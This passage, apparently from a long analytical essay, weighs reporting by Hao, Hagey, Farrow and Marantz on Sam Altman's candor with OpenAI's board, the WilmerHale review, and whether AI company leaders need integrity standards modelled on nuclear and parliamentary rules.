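Hagey and the people she interviewed knew that OpenAI's board had fired Altman for lack of candor, so earlier complaints about his candor would naturally stand out to them. Hagey also doesn't compare Altman with other founders. Many young founders exaggerate, and many managers complain about them, so readers cannot tell how unusual Altman's record at Loopt was.

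Some of the evidence, though, dates from before the outcome was known. Loopt's managers took their complaints about Altman to the board when nobody could have known that he would run OpenAI. In a 2017 email that Hao quotes, Sutskever told Altman that he and Brockman could not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to Altman, and added, "Your stated reasons have changed."

Hao also gives what may be the best link between Loopt and OpenAI. During the crisis, she writes, the directors confronted Altman with the allegation that he had invented McCauley's opinion about Toner's board seat. He replied, "Well, I thought you could have said that." If Hao's sources remembered this correctly, Altman treated something he thought possible as something that had happened, which is very close to the blurring Jacobstein described. It also fits Altman's testimony that he was not trying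 to deceive the board, since a person who doesn't keep track of that difference can say false things without intending to deceive.

Altman's time at Y Combinator fits the pattern less well. Livingston was hurt by how he divided his time, but he could have neglected one job for another without lying to anyone. Whether his colleagues there also thought him dishonest depends largely on which of Graham's reported statements is true.

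Hao reports a detail that complicates any explanation based on Altman alone. Graham admired Altman so much that he asked him what Y Combinator should put on its application form to find more people like him. Altman suggested asking applicants when they had most successfully hacked a non-computer system to their advantage, and Graham came to regard the question as one of the most important on the form. If investors look for this quality in founders, it helps explain Altman's rise, and his successor may well share it.

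### What the empire comparison can explain

Hao's thesis explains why the board lost better than it explains why the board wanted to fire Altman. Competition for money and computing power gives any chief executive a reason to hurry safety reviews and keep bad news from directors, but little reason to misreport a lawyer's opinion to his own chief technology officer, as Murati says Altman did. The heads of competing companies work under the same pressures, so Hao would need equally detailed reporting on them to show that the pressures produce this sort of conduct. Deck found the thesis compelling, but noticed that it often gets less attention when Hao returns to events at OpenAI's offices.

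Transformer's reviewer praised Hao's reporting but found many of her arguments flimsy. According to the review, Hao dismisses AGI because nobody can define intelligence, although OpenAI defines AGI by the work a system can do. The reviewer also thought she dismissed catastrophic risks as speculative and ignored how technology has raised life expectancy and reduced child mortality over the long run. The reviewer found her comparisons with slavery and colonialism, such as one between the AI boom and the cotton gin, distasteful and liable to trivialize those histories.

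The objection about AGI is a good one, but much of Hao's case holds even if the objection is right, because a company can use a vague mission to excuse what it does whether or not it eventually builds AGI. On economics, the two sides are partly talking about different periods. A technology can improve most people's lives over a century and still make some workers' lives worse for decades. Hao also says she does not reject AI as a whole, only the idea that people must give up their privacy, their agency and the value of their work to benefit from it.

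Hao's concession about violence weakens the analogy more than these objections do. The reviewer at I'd Rather Be Writing pointed out that AI companies have no armies and must obey the laws of the countries they work in, and that Hao develops only one specific parallel, with the British East India Company. Without conquest, much of the analogy describes very large companies with great bargaining power, which some critics call ordinary digital capitalism. The same reviewer doubted that small community projects could compete, since OpenAI had also begun with altruistic aims and then found it needed enormous sums of money. That is a fair criticism of Hao's remedy, though it supports her view that the pressures matter more than the founders' intentions.

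### The error about water in Chile

The best-known mistake in *Empire of AI* concerns the water use of a data center Google proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago. Hao wrote that it could use more than one thousand times as much water as the area's population of about 88,000. Undark (2025) reported that Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, questioned the figure and that Hao publicly thanked him.

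Hao (2025) traced the error to a Chilean government document that labeled residential water use in liters instead of cubic meters, making it appear 1,000 times too small. Google's environmental report allowed for 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year, and residents had used about 5.10 billion liters in 2019. The data center could therefore use about 1.05 times as much water as the population. Hao accepted that checking the document's figures for plausibility would have caught the problem. As labeled, the figures implied that each resident used about 160 milliliters a day, less than a glass of water.

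The corrected figure is still in dispute. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley estimated that the data center would use only about 22% as much water as the city. Hao used the maximum Google could draw. She did not lower it because researchers disagree on how much to lower it by, and companies sometimes ask for higher limits later. Her revised sentence says the data center "could use" this much, which is accurate for a maximum but may mislead readers who take it for a forecast. She also corrected a separate passage about AI's global water use, where she had written "consume" instead of "withdraw", since data centers and power plants return some of the water they withdraw.

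The mistake damages one of Hao's most striking examples of how AI companies take resources and suggests that she was not skeptical enough of a number that suited her argument. A reader might reasonably worry that she treated stories about Altman the same way. But her account of the boardroom does not depend on that document or any similar calculation, and Hagey reported most of the same events separately.

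## What readers conclude about integrity standards for AI company leaders

People who have read the same reporting on Altman draw different conclusions from it. Some think he was unfit to run OpenAI and that the board was right to fire him. Altman and the directors who joined later say he fell out with the old board and that this does not disqualify him. Hao thinks people spend too much time asking whether he is honest and too little asking why anyone should hold so much power.

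### Verdicts on Altman

The harshest reviewer, writing in Transformer, said that both books show a leader with "a concerning habit of dishonesty, deception, and manipulation", and that even people who worked closely with Altman concluded that he "should not be entrusted with developing AGI". Sutskever held that view in the autumn of 2023, but Murati did not, and she testified that she wanted Altman to stay.

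Zvi reached much the same conclusion on narrower grounds. If the facts in Hagey's article are true, he wrote, "any responsible board would have voted for Altman's removal". He thinks the directors fired Altman for misconduct for which any chief executive should lose his job, not out of fear of dangerous AI, and then botched the firing by not explaining their reasons. His argument is easier to test than Transformer's because it depends on what Altman said and did, and hardly at all on anyone's view of AGI.

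The Economist's reviewer thought Hao's concerns about Altman "seem valid" and wrote that a chief executive who does not seem fully trustworthy is a problem at any company, and more so at one like OpenAI. But the reviewer did not call Altman unfit or propose a remedy, and thought that some of the traits that had nearly wrecked OpenAI had also helped it get the money and computing power that put it ahead.

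OpenAI's later board defended Altman. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote a guest article for The Economist accusing him of working against the board's oversight, as The Decoder reported. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had joined the board as Toner and McCauley left, replied in the same magazine. They wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). Taylor and Summers could judge how Altman treated them, but their experience is weak evidence about 2023, because he had just lost his job over questions about his candor and regained it, which gave him a strong reason to be forthcoming with his new directors.

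Altman himself admits to more than Taylor and Summers did. In an April 2026 blog post, he wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse, or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. But at the trial a month later he defended his honesty, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

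Sutskever, one of the people who fired Altman, complained that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced, which gives Altman's account some support. He also remembered Toner telling OpenAI's executives after the firing that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, a view he disagreed with. But inexperience explains only how the directors went about the firing, not why senior colleagues had brought them complaints about Altman's honesty.

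In May 2026 Cadwalladr asked Hao whether things would be better if Altman were more upright. Hao said character matters to the extent that these people have gained enormous power, but replacing a bad person with a good one is the wrong way to think about the problem. "The fundamental issue is a structural one," she said. Whoever holds these posts makes decisions for billions of people who have no formal way to hold them accountable.

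Sutskever has moved some way toward this view. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him about it in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that the person in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing that person "will be a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job, though worth trying. His comparison arguably supports Hao's remedy, since democracies hold elections and let courts overrule the winners rather than relying on politicians to be honest, but he did not draw that conclusion himself.

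### What WilmerHale found and OpenAI published

The WilmerHale review is the closest thing to an official finding on Altman's conduct. Taylor and Summers led the special committee that hired the firm in December 2023. WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing the findings.

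According to the summary, the firing followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

This falls well short of clearing him. A board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal, and the summary contains no finding on whether any particular statement by Altman was true. WilmerHale even concluded that the board's announcement, including its phrase about candor, accurately stated the directors' reasons. Its clearest criticism was that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman a chance to address their concerns.

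Taylor and Summers later used the finding about safety against Toner and McCauley. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objected that this attacked a straw man, since the old board had never claimed that an immediate safety problem prompted the firing. He is right about the announcement, which gave candor as the board's concern. The two positions are easy to reconcile, because a director can insist on the truth about a safety approval without believing that the product is dangerous.

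OpenAI published the summary but no report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. It later emerged that no written report existed and that the lawyers had briefed directors orally. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received the briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members told the two reporters that doubts about the review might make another review necessary.

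Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, called the investigation "mostly fake". That seems too strong, given the scale of the review and its criticism of how the board had treated Altman. But without a report, outsiders cannot tell which allegations the lawyers examined or how Altman answered them.

In response to the review, Toner and McCauley wished the new board well and repeated what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Altman said he should have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care".

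### The New Yorker investigation

Farrow and Marantz's *New Yorker* investigation, published on 6 April 2026, is the fullest account since the two books. The reporters told the magazine's editor in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they spoke to more than a hundred people with close connections to Altman, and to Altman himself more than a dozen times. According to Tech Brew, they also drew on Sutskever's memos and on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei kept while at OpenAI.

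Amodei's notes are probably the most valuable addition. He left OpenAI in 2020, so the notes he took there cannot depend on Murati's screenshots from 2023. He wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Sutskever reached the same conclusion, though he and Amodei were never close friends.

One episode concerns Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any other organization that came close to building AGI safely before it did. Amodei put this clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to preserve it. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed even though Amodei read it aloud, and Amodei had to get a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this. The contract could confirm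 the provision's wording but not Altman's denial, and Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Farrow and Marantz also report that when Altman became chief executive, he agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. The board was alarmed when it later learned of this, because the agreement seemed to give two of his subordinates a power that belonged to the directors. Altman disputes that he made the promise in exchange for the job, and Brockman calls it informal, but all three men confirm that the pact existed, which makes it one of the few claims about Altman that everyone involved accepts.

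In 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the reporters that the team got between one and two percent. Researchers thought OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. Its records of computer use could presumably show who is right.

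Readers disagreed about how much the Altman profile added. Manton (2026), in *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, found "very little new" in it. Zvi thought it was mostly fair, but written at times to make ordinary events look suspicious. NonZero Newsletter noted that many of the people who described Altman as duplicitous were anonymous.

Farrow and Marantz were more cautious than some of their readers. They found smaller incidents that added up, but no single piece of decisive evidence. Farrow said that most of their sources felt they could not rely on Altman for "any baseline of truth". But he did not conclude that Altman was a villain, and he suspects that Altman often believes what he is saying at the time.

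Altman called the article "incendiary" in a blog post he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. In the post, he apologizes and defends his work in general terms. He answers particular allegations mostly in the article itself, where he often says that he does not remember an incident or remembers it differently.

### What an integrity standard requires

Farrow thinks the firing showed that the industry had not settled whether the people who run AI companies should meet the same standards as other executives or whether the job requires "an elevated level of integrity". When he and Marantz asked Altman, Altman replied that a lot of businesses could have a huge effect on society. He later sent a statement saying that the job does demand "a heightened level of integrity". So Altman and his critics agree on the principle, but to turn it into a standard, somebody has to define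 the test, investigate suspected breaches, hear the accused person's answer and impose a penalty.

American nuclear plants have standards like this. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's access rule, a plant operator must have high assurance that people are trustworthy and reliable before letting them enter protected areas without an escort. The operator checks their employment, credit and criminal histories, asks about their character and arranges a psychological assessment. The penalty is exclusion from those areas, and people who lose their access can learn the reasons, supply more information and have someone impartial review the decision.

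But the access rule applies to people who can reach the equipment, and a power company's chief executive may never need that access. The commission's rules on information are a closer model for the dispute about Altman. Any information an operator gives the commission must be complete and accurate in all material respects, and the operator must volunteer information with significant implications for public safety. If employees knowingly give the commission or the operator false information on a matter important to the commission, its investigators can investigate them as individuals. The accused can respond and request a hearing, and the commission can bar them from nuclear work for years.

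In one example involving a public official, the British House of Commons asked its Committee of Privileges in 2022 to investigate whether Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had misled it about gatherings in Downing Street during the Covid lockdowns. Most of the committee's seven members came from Johnson's own party. The committee had to decide whether his statements were misleading and, if so, whether he had made them by honest mistake, recklessly or deliberately. It collected its own evidence instead of relying on an earlier civil service inquiry.

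Johnson had lawyers, testified under oath and saw the proposed criticisms before publication. He denied deliberately misleading anyone, called the committee a "kangaroo court" and resigned from Parliament. In June 2023 the committee found that he had deliberately misled the House and said it would have recommended suspending him for 90 days if he had not resigned.

Much of the argument about Altman would be clearer if people distinguished between mistakes, recklessness and intent. Zvi calls most of the incidents lies, while Altman calls them misunderstandings. Neither term describes a chief executive who tells his directors that a model has its approvals without bothering to check.

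### How far the books' evidence would go

An investigator needs much less evidence to open an inquiry than to reach a finding. Toner's allegation about the safety approvals would easily justify an inquiry, because she is a named witness describing a specific statement that an investigator could check against records. To find against Altman, the investigator would also have to establish what he told the directors and what he knew at the time. Murati's account of the legal department's advice is specific enough for an inquiry too.

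The complaint about ChatGPT is closer to a finding, but only that Altman failed to disclose it to the board. Unless a rule required him to tell the board about new products, an investigator could do little more than criticize this as bad governance. If he had a duty to volunteer important safety information, as nuclear operators do, the investigator could enforce it, at least where a product raised safety concerns.

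The allegation that Altman made up McCauley's opinion is more serious and harder to prove from the books. Hao attributes to him a reply to the directors that would be close to an admission if he said it, but readers do not know who gave her the quotation. An investigator would have to ask the directors on the record whether they heard it, and ask Altman whether he said it.

People had good reasons to speak anonymously about OpenAI, including its exit agreements. But Altman cannot properly answer accusers he cannot identify, and readers cannot tell how many accusers are repeating the same story. Secondhand accounts can lead an investigator to a witness or a document, but they should not replace either.

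*Empire of AI* has won awards for the quality of Hao's reporting. But prize juries do not question witnesses or hear Altman's defense, so the awards do not settle whether he deceived his board, let alone whether AI companies need a special standard for their leaders.

The directors did not need proof of this kind to dismiss him, because a board can reasonably remove a chief executive it no longer believes. Barring him from a whole industry would be a much heavier penalty, so a regulator should have to prove much more to impose it.

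### Whether dishonesty toward a board makes a leader dangerous

The argument for integrity standards is that directors learn about most of a company's work from its executives. If a chief executive misreports a safety approval, the board may allow a release that it would otherwise have stopped. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus imagines a future model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack, and asks whether readers would want Altman deciding alone whether to release it. He suggests outside review of such decisions. Such review would be sensible under an honest chief executive too, so his proposal is closer to Hao's position than his criticism of Altman might suggest.

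On the other hand, people who are dishonest about one thing may not be dishonest about everything. Farrow and Marantz recount that Altman apparently told colleagues he was a champion ping-pong player and turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman says this was probably a joke. Even if it wasn't, it is poor evidence of how he would handle a dangerous model. Other people at a company can also catch what its leader misses or misreports, as Murati says she did with GPT-4 Turbo.

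Zvi thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, yet in 2025 he wrote that OpenAI had released its models more responsibly than many of its competitors, though less responsibly than Anthropic. If he is right, a chief executive's honesty is a poor indicator of how careful the company is. An honest leader can also underestimate a risk and tell the board that all is well.

The inference is more convincing when it concerns oversight. Lying to a board makes it less able to prevent a disaster, though it does not show that the leader will cause one. One unnamed board member described the problem to Farrow and Marantz as "a practical inability to govern the company". This mattered a great deal at OpenAI because the company had presented its nonprofit board as the safeguard against its own commercial interests.

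Evidence about Altman cannot show that AI executives in general are unusually dishonest. Vetting might not have stopped Altman, since Loopt's board knew of complaints about his honesty and kept him.

One case can still reveal a gap in the rules. When the directors and Altman disagreed about what he had told them, no outside body was responsible for establishing the truth. The witnesses testified under oath only because a competitor sued, and the jury decided the lawsuit on the statute of limitations. The same dispute could arise between another chief executive and board, and outsiders would be no better able to resolve it.

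Any complaints procedure would also attract people with other motives. Farrow said Altman's rivals had been circulating claims about him that did not hold up when Farrow looked into them. A rule requiring accurate safety information would be harder to abuse than a general test of character, because a complainant would have to identify a false statement or a missing fact. It could also cover everyone who reports on safety, from researchers to the chief executive.

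Hao would probably object that accurate information does little for people who cannot or do not want to act on it. OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025 that left its nonprofit with about 26% of the company. Farrow and Marantz report that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Better information would help those directors oversee Altman only if they were willing to use it against a company they also help direct.
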